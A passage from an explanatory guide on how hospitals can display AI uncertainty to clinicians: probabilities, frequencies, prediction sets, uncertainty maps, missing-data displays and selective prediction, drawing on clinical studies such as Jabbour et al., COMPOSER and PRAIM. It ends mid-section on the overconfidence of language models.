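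Clinicians can also confuse one kind of percentage with another. If a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, one product may display "pneumonia 10%" and another "no pneumonia, 90% confident". A third may display an uncertainty score, where a higher number means less certainty. A label that names the event, such as "chance of pneumonia", avoids most of this confusion.

Clinicians can also follow a wrong result even when they see its uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. The model misclassified six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses (40 percent) to those six.

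The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance. That may be true, but nobody in the experiment saw the classifications without the scores, so the scores could have lowered agreement with the classifications, raised it or made no difference. The uncertainty score was low for three of the six wrong classifications, which gave the experts a reason to agree with them.

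A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of patients, which can make a hard calculation much easier. In the survey of US practitioners described earlier, the typical respondent greatly overestimated the chance that a patient who tests positive for a rare disease has it. The statement "Of 51 people who test positive, one has the disease" gives clinicians that chance without requiring them to calculate it.

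Frequencies may also improve how people rely on AI. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening. When people saw the model's uncertainty as a frequency, they adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their first opinion. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected how well people made decisions with the AI, so one format may not suit all staff.

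A displayed frequency should be based on real patients' outcomes. In the earlier reliability table, only 62 of the hospital's 100 patients with a score of 80 percent had pneumonia, so displaying that raw score as "80 of 100 patients like this had pneumonia" would be false.

### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

Suppliers often state a system's overall accuracy, which is the same for every patient. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared overall accuracy with figures that change from case to case. The 272 participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, using a short table of facts about each person, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

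One group had no AI. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction. One of them saw nothing else, and the other three also saw either the AI's overall accuracy of 80 percent, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. The researchers identified similar people by training a decision tree to sort cases by whether the AI tended to get them right.

The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the confidence score and the similar-case figure were suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The last three columns of the table compare the odds that participants followed the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high as in that group.

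| What participants saw | Correct answers | AI right | AI wrong, low figures | AI wrong, high figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Stating the overall accuracy seems to have made people follow the AI slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong predictions could be due to chance. The two case-by-case figures led people to follow more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones that came with a warning. But they also led people to follow more of the wrong predictions that came with a high figure.

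*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians. It evidently describes the same experiment, since the number of participants, the five conditions and four of the five authors match. It reports that showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions, which fits the table, and that showing information about similar cases did.

The detailed results don't support their further claim that this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In those cases, people who saw the similar-case figure followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. Confidence scores produced slightly more correct answers overall, but that difference could easily be chance too.

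The experiment gives a hospital good reason to show clinicians a figure for each case rather than a single accuracy figure, but little reason to choose the AI's record on similar cases over a confidence score. Even the first conclusion needs testing on clinicians, who, unlike the participants, seldom learn within seconds whether they were right.

The experiment also shows the need to check how many of the system's errors come with a high score before displaying scores to clinicians. If 20 of 100 errors do, the score will alert clinicians to most of the other 80, but if 70 do, it may well increase over-reliance.

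An AI's record on similar cases depends on how the hospital defines "similar". The hospital can group patients by score, diagnosis or features such as age and type of scanner, and each choice may give a different figure. Small groups also produce extreme figures. "Right in 6 of 6 similar patients" looks better than "right in 45 of 50", but is much weaker evidence. Showing the counts rather than "100%" and "90%" lets the clinician see how many cases are behind each figure.

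### Categories and ranges

Categories such as "low", "moderate" and "high" are quick to read but don't show where the boundaries between them lie. In the traffic-light display described earlier, patients with scores of 50 and 79 both get an amber light, while a patient with a score of 80 gets a red one.

A hospital can give uncertainty categories a clearer meaning by measuring how often the system errs in each. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, which tests software that outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. They divided 50 test patients into three groups by the software's uncertainty. The software mislabelled 2.1 percent of pixels in the low-uncertainty group, 8.7 percent in the middle group and 18.4 percent in the high-uncertainty group.

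The researchers also tested a single warning threshold. About one in ten of the scans that fell below it, and so got no warning, still had an unreliable outline. A clinician who reads "low uncertainty" as "no need to check" would miss those. They caution that their threshold applies only to their model and type of scan.

A range shows how firm an estimate is. If a model's estimate of the probability of pneumonia could plausibly lie between 40 and 70 percent, a doctor who treats above 30 percent can treat without further information, but one who treats above 60 percent has a reason to order another test first. So a range is most useful when the display also marks the threshold for the decision.

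People often misread ranges. Rollwagen and colleagues built a system that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need over the next 30 days, and tested it with nurses and shift planners. The forecasts came with 95 percent prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the actual number 95 percent of the time. Participants often misread the intervals and felt less confident in their decisions when they saw them. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but the misreadings are clearly a fault in the display.

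Clinicians' preferences can be misleading too. For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues showed five heart specialists at a children's hospital three sketches of a patient's changing risk of cardiac arrest. One sketch had an error band around the risk line, another used larger marks where the model was more certain, and the third changed the colour where the model was less certain.

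All five clinicians preferred the error band at first. But when they discussed what they would do for the patient, the band led them to talk mainly about the risk score, while the sketch with marks of different sizes led all of them to talk about the score and its uncertainty together. They distrusted the colour version because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. Five interviews can't establish which sketch leads to better care, but they show that the format clinicians prefer may not be the one that makes them consider uncertainty.

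A distribution plot shows more detail than a range. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that suggests which of four treatments a patient needs, such as those for depression or panic disorder. The model's estimates are displayed as violin plots, which are widest at the values the model gives the highest probability. An estimate is fairly certain if its plot has a narrow peak and uncertain if the plot is long and thin.

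The psychologists said the plots supported their trust because they expected such decisions to be ambiguous. They worked with made-up patient records and said they would trust the system only for low-risk tasks, such as preparing for an interview with the patient. The study did not measure whether the plots helped them spot wrong suggestions.

### Lists of possible diagnoses

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that grows longer as the model's uncertainty increases. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people can use such lists. In the study, 450 members of the public each did one of three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help,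 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set.

In all three tasks, people answered correctly more often with prediction sets than with fixed lists of three answers, although both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with prediction sets and 55.4 percent with fixed lists. People gained most when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers lengthened the sets in the emotion task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent.

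No group saw only the model's first choice, though a comparison with such a group may matter most to a hospital. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2 percent of the time, so people with prediction sets would have done better by always accepting it. People with sets also tended to do worse than people with no help on several kinds of object that the model recognized poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

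Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that a set gives no sign of which diagnosis on it is more likely. Suppose a doctor would start a heart failure drug if the chance of heart failure were at least 40 percent, and the screen shows "pneumonia or heart failure". Hullman and colleagues describe several ways of using a set, and these lead to different decisions:

- The doctor treats the diagnoses on the list as equally likely. Heart failure then has a chance of 50 percent, and the doctor starts the drug.
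- The doctor keeps their own view but gives the list 90 percent of the probability. If they first thought that pneumonia had a chance of 20 percent and heart failure 10 percent, these rise to 60 and 30 percent, and the doctor doesn't start the drug.
- The doctor ignores probabilities and chooses the treatment that would do the least harm in the worst case on the list. The decision then depends on how dangerous it is to treat, or fail to treat, each condition.

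The list doesn't show the model's 30 percent estimate for heart failure. The second approach also wrongly applies the 90 percent guarantee to a single patient's list.

These two papers conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues asked people to pick one answer and counted every mistake equally. A doctor can treat two conditions at once or wait for a test, and some mistakes are far more harmful than others. Prediction sets can narrow the list of possible answers, but choosing a treatment usually requires probabilities as well.

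Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described prediction sets as useful for ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and for identifying patients who should stay in hospital. Ruling out is risky because the sets can miss a serious disease much more often than their overall error rate suggests, as happened with severe diabetic eye disease in the study described earlier. A hospital should therefore check how often the sets include each dangerous condition when patients have it, before staff treat its absence as reassuring.

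If the probabilities are calibrated, the screen can show them beside each diagnosis, such as "pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30%, other causes 15%". *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this. It found that clinicians did better with a probability for each possible diagnosis than with similar images retrieved from a database.

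### Boxes, example images and maps of doubt

A box on a scan shows where the model found something, but not how likely the finding is to be correct. In 2022, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested boxes with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw the advice with boxes around the important areas, and others saw it with a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis.

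When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with boxes and 85.3 percent with example images. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6 percent of the time with boxes and 26.1 percent with example images, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also followed advice with boxes more quickly, whether or not it was correct, which suggests that the boxes led them to check less.

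With this mix of correct and wrong advice, overall accuracy was about 75.5 percent with the boxes and 70.5 percent with the other format. But a physician who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75 percent. Accuracy also depended far more on whether the advice was correct than on how it was displayed. Accuracy differed by nearly 70 percentage points between correct and wrong advice with boxes, and by only 7.5 points between the two formats when the advice was correct.

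The advice also came with a confidence score between 65 and 94 percent. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the score was below 80 percent, and helped the other physicians only if it was 80 percent or higher. The other physicians may have needed reassurance before they would act on a box, while radiologists may have used the box to find something they could then judge for themselves.

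The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers changed the pictures along with the score. They drew tighter boxes and chose more typical example images for high-confidence advice. They also assigned the scores at random, so advice with a high score was no more likely to be right. Physicians seem to have largely ignored the scores, since the level of confidence made no clear difference to how useful they found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. A real score that helps separate right from wrong advice might have more effect.

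Clinicians can easily read too much into a box that marks the part of an image an AI used. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) describes a dermatologist who sees that an AI based its diagnosis on the lower left of a mole. If the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, they will assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have responded to a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

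Chanda and colleagues built a system that gives a diagnosis and names the features behind it. Dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses. These results don't show whether they also relied on it more.

Unlike a box, an uncertainty map colours the areas where the model is unsure. Duan and colleagues had nine physicians review AI outlines of spinal tuberculosis on 30 scans, half of them with such a map. With the map, average trust was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without it, and average review time was 39 seconds, compared with 45. Trust rose most among the most junior doctors.

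More trust and faster review don't show that the physicians relied on the outlines more appropriately. The map may have directed their attention to the right places, or it may have made the software look more careful than it was. The researchers deliberately included ten scans with poor outlines, and a good warning should lower trust in those. But they reported one average for good and poor outlines together and did not measure whether physicians corrected the errors. The map did mark the faulty area in four of the five worst failures, so it is worth testing whether physicians act on it.

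### Showing that an input is missing

A model may still produce a score when a blood test is missing or a sensor has come loose. The software often fills the gap with an average or the last known value, and the result can look as certain as any other. The clinician then cannot tell that part of the patient's data is a guess.

All five heart specialists interviewed by Harrigan and colleagues named gaps in the data as a source of uncertainty. Four said they took less notice of a model when they knew of a problem with data collection, such as a lead that had fallen off the patient. They wanted to see which measurements led to a change in risk or uncertainty. Harrigan and colleagues suggest that showing the sources of uncertainty may affect trust more than showing its size.

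An example from Wang and colleagues shows why it helps to display the source of uncertainty. A lung cancer model wrongly classified a 71-year-old man as positive, with an uncertainty score of 0.916. Their method attributed 0.48 of this, about half, to the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that the entry was not enough and that they needed to know how much the man smoked. With only the total score, the oncologist would have known to be careful but not what to ask the patient.

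Such breakdowns can also mislead clinicians. When Wang and colleagues showed their five experts which parts of each blood cell image had caused the uncertainty, confidence tended to rise for correct classifications and fall for wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. But in four responses, an expert's confidence rose after seeing the breakdown for a wrong classification with a low score.

A display of missing data should name the missing input, give the time of the last reading and state what the software used instead. It should also distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result is late, because clinicians often skip a test when they think the patient is well. Most useful of all is to show whether the gap matters. The software can do this by running the model again with plausible values, as in this invented example:

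> Chance of pneumonia: 35%. No oxygen reading since 06:10, so the model assumed a normal value. With a low reading, the chance would be 58%.

A doctor who treats when the chance is above 40 percent can see that the patient's oxygen is worth measuring now. If the chance with a low reading were only 37 percent, the missing value would not affect the decision, and a small note would be enough.

### A procedure for choosing a format

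No format has worked best for every task, and many of the experiments tested members of the public or measured only trust. A hospital therefore has to choose a format for a particular decision and test it on its own staff.

1. **Write down the decision.** "Start antibiotics now, or wait for the blood test?" is specific enough to design for, but "support the diagnosis of pneumonia" is not. Include the probability at which clinicians would change their plan, if they can agree on one.

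2. **Check what the system can provide.** A percentage or a frequency needs calibration on local patients. A prediction set needs a check of how often it includes each dangerous diagnosis, and a record on similar cases needs enough of them. If the product supplies only an unexplained score, the hospital should not present it as a probability.

3. **Choose two candidates that fit the decision.** The table below suggests where to start. One candidate should be as simple as possible, such as the prediction alone, so that the test can show whether the extra information helps.

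| What the clinician has to decide | Format to try first | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to treat or test one condition | Percentage or natural frequency | The threshold for action, and a range if it crosses the threshold |
| Which of several diagnoses to pursue | List of diagnoses | A probability for each one |
| Which part of a scan to check | Marked region or uncertainty map | How often the system misses findings elsewhere |
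| Whether to follow the system for an unusual patient | Record on similar cases | The number of cases and what makes them similar |
| Which patient to see first | Category | The share of patients in each category who had the condition |

4. **Design the display for missing data at the same time.** Test it with a record that has an old value, a record that has no value and a record with a sensor fault. None of them should look like a complete record.

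5. **Ask clinicians what the display means.** Show it to a few of them and ask, "Of 100 patients with this result, how many would have pneumonia?" For a prediction set, ask whether the diagnoses are equally likely and whether the true one could be missing. If several people give the same wrong answer, change the display rather than adding a paragraph of instructions.

6. **Test decisions with both formats.** Record each decision twice, as in the reliance test described earlier, and use each format for half of the cases. The cases should include correct results, wrong results with high uncertainty, and wrong results with low uncertainty. Report these groups separately, because a format can help with one and do harm with another. Then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in the hospital.

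7. **Choose the format that leads to better decisions.** Count missed cases and false alarms separately if one is much worse than the other. Trust scores and preferences can decide between formats that perform equally well, but should not outweigh a difference in errors. If the simpler format does just as well, use it, because busy clinicians will have less to read.

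## Deciding when the system should withhold its prediction

A system can also withhold the predictions it rates as unreliable and leave those cases to the clinician, which researchers call selective prediction. Uncertain predictions can do harm. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, they made radiologists less accurate, so hiding them might have helped. But clinicians then have to handle many of the hardest cases alone, and being told that a prediction was withheld can itself influence their decisions.

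### Threshold, coverage and error

The developer chooses a measure of confidence and a threshold, and the system shows only the predictions that reach the threshold. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers shown ÷ cases the system answers

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the measure is good at picking out errors, also lowers the error among answered cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Chow in 1970. It credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with developing risk-coverage curves, which plot the error at every level of coverage, for modern neural networks.

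In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), withholding the most uncertain 5 percent of predictions on brain tumour scans raised accuracy on the rest from about 96 to 98 percent. For every 1,000 scans, the system would withhold 50 predictions, of which about 18 would have been wrong and 32 right. A useful uncertainty measure can therefore withhold more correct predictions than wrong ones.

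The developer should set the threshold on one group of patients and test it on another. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of AI models reading brain scans, notes that a threshold chosen after seeing the outcomes gives the best coverage for that sample, but that this isn't guaranteed for new data. A threshold also can't separate answers with the same confidence, so if a model gives 90 percent confidence for half of its answers, the system has to show all of those or none.

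### The effect on total errors

In the first hospital of the earlier example, the pneumonia model gives 80 false alerts and misses 40 cases per 1,000 patients, so clinicians who follow every prediction make 120 errors. If the system withholds its 200 most uncertain predictions, which include 70 of the errors, the error rate among the predictions it shows falls from 12 percent to 6.3 percent (50 of 800).

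A supplier could truthfully advertise that fall, but clinicians still have to diagnose the other 200 patients. If they are right about 75 percent of them, they make 50 errors, which brings the total to 100. If withholding the prediction lowers their accuracy to 65 percent, they make 70 errors and the total is 120 again, so withholding has not reduced errors overall.

The break-even point is 65 percent because the model would have been right about 130 of the 200 patients. Withholding predictions reduces errors only if clinicians do better on those cases without the predictions than they would with them. The table shows other thresholds for the same invented model.

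| Cases withheld | Errors among answered cases | Total errors if clinicians are right on 75% of withheld cases | Total if they are right on 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 78 of 900 (8.7%) | 103 | 113 |
| 200 | 50 of 800 (6.3%) | 100 | 120 |
| 400 | 24 of 600 (4%) | 124 | 164 |

The error rate among answered cases keeps falling, but total errors start to rise. When the system withholds 400 cases instead of 200, it hides 200 more predictions, of which 174 were right. Clinicians would probably do better on these easier cases than the table assumes, but they would have to be right 87 percent of the time to match the system.

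The kind of error matters as well. Suppose the total number of errors falls from 120 to 100, but missed cases of pneumonia rise from 40 to 60 while false alarms fall from 80 to 40. The hospital then has 40 fewer false alarms but 20 more missed cases, and this change does more harm than good if a missed case is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, show how to choose a threshold that takes people's accuracy into account. Their AI scored wildlife camera photographs for the chance that an animal was present. They searched for the range of scores within which handing images to people would give the highest combined accuracy, with a cap on the share of images handed over. A hospital could do the same using past scans that clinicians had read without AI, but this assumes that clinicians read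 scans the same way after an AI has declined to answer.

### Hiding, marking or referring a case

A system can withhold a prediction in three ways. It can show nothing, which is simple but ambiguous. On a ward where an alert means high risk, a nurse will naturally read a blank screen as low risk. It can mark the result as indeterminate, so the clinician knows the system has not given a prediction. Or it can refer the case to a second reader, which ensures that somebody looks at it again but takes staff time. An extra ten minutes on each of 200 cases adds up to about 33 hours.

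Sometimes the system needs more information, such as the missing oxygen reading described earlier, rather than another person to review the case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking for more facts about the patient from handing the case to a clinician.

Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people when an AI defers a case to them. Participants judged 80 images on which the AI had deferred. For each image, they saw the AI's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both, or neither. They did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. By design, the AI was wrong about half of these images, so participants lost little by not seeing its predictions.

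### What clinicians did when the AI withheld a prediction

The most direct test with clinicians gave a less favourable result. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. The study used written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, COPD or any combination of the three. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the causes.

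Each clinician judged nine patients, rating the likelihood of each condition and choosing whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's score for all three conditions. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, but with the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong one. Three of the six patients had at least one wrong score.

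Before continuing, the second group had to pass a knowledge check by choosing the statement that a deferring tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

The table gives the results for the conditions that the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
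| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Withholding the AI's wrong predictions prevented almost all the extra unnecessary treatments they caused. But clinicians still missed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

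Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, returned almost to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy recovered less, reaching 55 percent compared with 62 percent without AI. This gap could be due to chance, so the rise in missed treatments, though a serious warning, needs to be confirmed in another study.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the knowledge check, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the AI gives heart failure a high score and defers on pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the clinician may treat it without checking for pneumonia. This second explanation could also account for the different result found by Bondi and colleagues, whose AI made only one prediction per image. A hospital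 could test a more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia was not assessed. Please check for it."

Experience with decision support tools may help. The 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice missed 30 percent of needed treatments without AI and 43 percent when the AI deferred. The 78 who had used one missed 35 and 37 percent, and their treatment accuracy recovered fully. But the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain their recovery, since physicians' accuracy recovered by only 2 percentage points overall, compared with 13 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

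The experiment also made withholding look easier than it is. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so only about 11 percent of the withheld predictions were correct, compared with 65 percent in the pneumonia example. A real system that relies on an uncertainty score will hide many more correct predictions, so clinicians will lose useful advice more often.

Withholding some advice could also affect whether people accept the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) with 455 people making personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone then received advice on two more decisions. Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, those whose AI had sometimes withheld advice accepted the advice 53 percent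 of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who had always received it. Among the other participants, the rates were 68 and 73 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians may resemble the first group, because they are confident in their own field. Jabbour and colleagues' results show no sign of harm. When the AI's prediction was correct and visible, clinicians chose the right treatment 83 percent of the time in the group with withholding and 81 percent in the group without it.

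### A sepsis model with an "indeterminate" result

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that withholds predictions for patients unlike those it was trained on. The model first compares a patient's data with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the data fit neither set well enough, because of a wrong entry, missing tests or an unusual patient, the model returns "indeterminate" instead of calculating a risk score.

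Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on intensive care and emergency patients at two US medical centres. It makes repeated predictions during each stay. The model marked about 20 percent of predictions as indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8 percent for patients with sepsis. Typically, about 1 percent of patients with sepsis had only indeterminate results in the period when a warning would have been useful.

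In intensive care at the second centre, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Withholding predictions may not account for the whole difference, because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently. The share of alarms that were correct was almost the same, at 24 percent for COMPOSER and 23 percent for the simpler network, so staff would get far fewer alarms but could not rely on each one much more.

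The researchers admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low score. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by whether the provisional risk is high or low and whether data are missing, so that the system can recommend something specific, such as another blood test. A hospital could also track how often results are indeterminate, because a rise may mean that the model needs an update.

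COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the nearly two years before. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or fewer than two each, and replied to over half that they would notify a physician immediately. Of the patients with sepsis, 9.5 percent died in hospital, while a model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4 percent.

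The results are encouraging evidence for the alert as a whole, but they don't show that withholding predictions saved lives. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Nurses received an alert only when the score passed a threshold, so an indeterminate result probably looked the same to them as a low score.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER that gives some cases a second automated check. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it is unreliable, a language model considers 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and others that resemble it.

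### Mammograms that the AI reads only when it is confident

Breast screening suits selective prediction well because most mammograms are normal and, in many European programmes, two radiologists already read every examination and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a scheme from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. An AI estimates the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. When its uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual. The researchers used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the thresholds and the other half to test the scheme.

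The German PRAIM study tested a more cautious scheme in daily use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as normal and flagged 1.5 percent as highly suspicious. It showed no prediction for the remaining 42 percent. Radiologists still read every examination. If they called an examination normal that the AI had flagged as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted them to reconsider.

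| | Radboud scheme | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of test | Simulation with past examinations | Daily screening, without random assignment |
| Examinations with a confident AI result | 38% | 58% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.6 and 6.7 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 23.6 and 23.9 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Effect on radiologists' work | 38% fewer readings | 43% less time on examinations tagged normal than on the others |

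The AI in the Radboud scheme was more accurate when its predictions were certain (AUROC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87), so its uncertainty measure was useful. But the simulation uses radiologists' decisions from the original screening, before any AI was involved. It assumes they would read an examination the same way if they knew the AI's prediction was uncertain, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt that.

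PRAIM avoids this problem because radiologists worked with the AI on current patients. They found one more cancer per 1,000 women with no increase in recalls. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses among 260,739 women, or 0.8 per 1,000, so its confident warnings probably account for most of the gain. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and often did so for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Much of the increase was in very early cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

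Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, radiologists would have 56.7 percent fewer to read, and detection would still be 16.7 percent higher than without AI. But they would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among those examinations. Most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The Radboud researchers, quoted in the US health care publication AJMC, suggest a compromise in which the AI reads alone only when it predicts with certainty that the risk is low.

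### When withholding is a poor choice

Withholding a prediction is a poor choice when clinicians are less accurate than the model even on the cases where it is least accurate. That may be true of junior staff at night or of generalists reading specialist images. A hospital can check by having these clinicians judge a sample of cases where the system would withhold its prediction, showing the prediction for half and a deferral message for the rest.

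Withholding predictions also works badly with thresholds from another hospital. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends for or against a biopsy of a lump in the thyroid gland. It refers an image to a radiologist when its five networks disagree or the probability of cancer is neither high nor low. On images from the collection used to develop it, it referred 31 percent, and it advised against a biopsy for only 14 of 3,574 cancers. With the same thresholds, it referred 84 percent of images from another collection. Staff can at least tell from so many referrals that something is wrong, but the system then saves them little work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography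 AI in the British health service also revealed a shift in the data that required new thresholds.

A system may withhold its predictions in the cases where clinicians most need them. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a common rule based on entropy withheld predictions for 20 percent of all cases but 42 percent of critical ones. A rule designed around the critical conditions withheld predictions for 27 percent of critical cases.

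Withholding predictions may also disadvantage some groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that withholding can widen gaps in accuracy between groups even as average accuracy improves. For example, if a model is often confident but wrong about older patients, a stricter threshold may hide more of its correct predictions for them than its wrong ones. A hospital should ask how often the system gives a prediction for each group and how often those predictions are wrong. Withholding worked better with models that were equally accurate for all groups beforehand.

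An uncertain prediction can still be useful. A well-calibrated estimate of 50 percent may be far above a doctor's threshold for treatment, but a rule that withholds predictions near 50 percent would hide it. Withholding makes more sense when the prediction is meaningless, for instance because a sensor has come loose or the scan shows the wrong part of the body.

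## Handling uncertainty in answers written by language models

Language models seldom withhold an answer unless prompted to. If a doctor asks why a patient is breathless, a model will usually write a few confident paragraphs, even if the question omits much of what a colleague would want to know. Training rewards a model for text that reads like an expert's, and such text can still be wrong.

Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports on tests of language models by Maximin Lange and his colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model would give a fluent recommendation for a patient whose circumstances its training had not covered, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. Lange says a thoughtful clinician would have asked for more information first.

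The article also covers a study in which Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues gave 29 written cases to 21 language models. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping several diagnoses open while information was still coming in. A reader therefore can't assume that a diagnosis missing from the answer has been ruled out.

### Four ways to measure confidence in an answer

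Suppose a doctor asks a language model: "A 74-year-old woman with known heart failure has been breathless for two days, with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C. What is the most likely cause?" The model answers "pneumonia" and recommends antibiotics. Four common methods measure how uncertain that answer is. The numbers in this example are invented.

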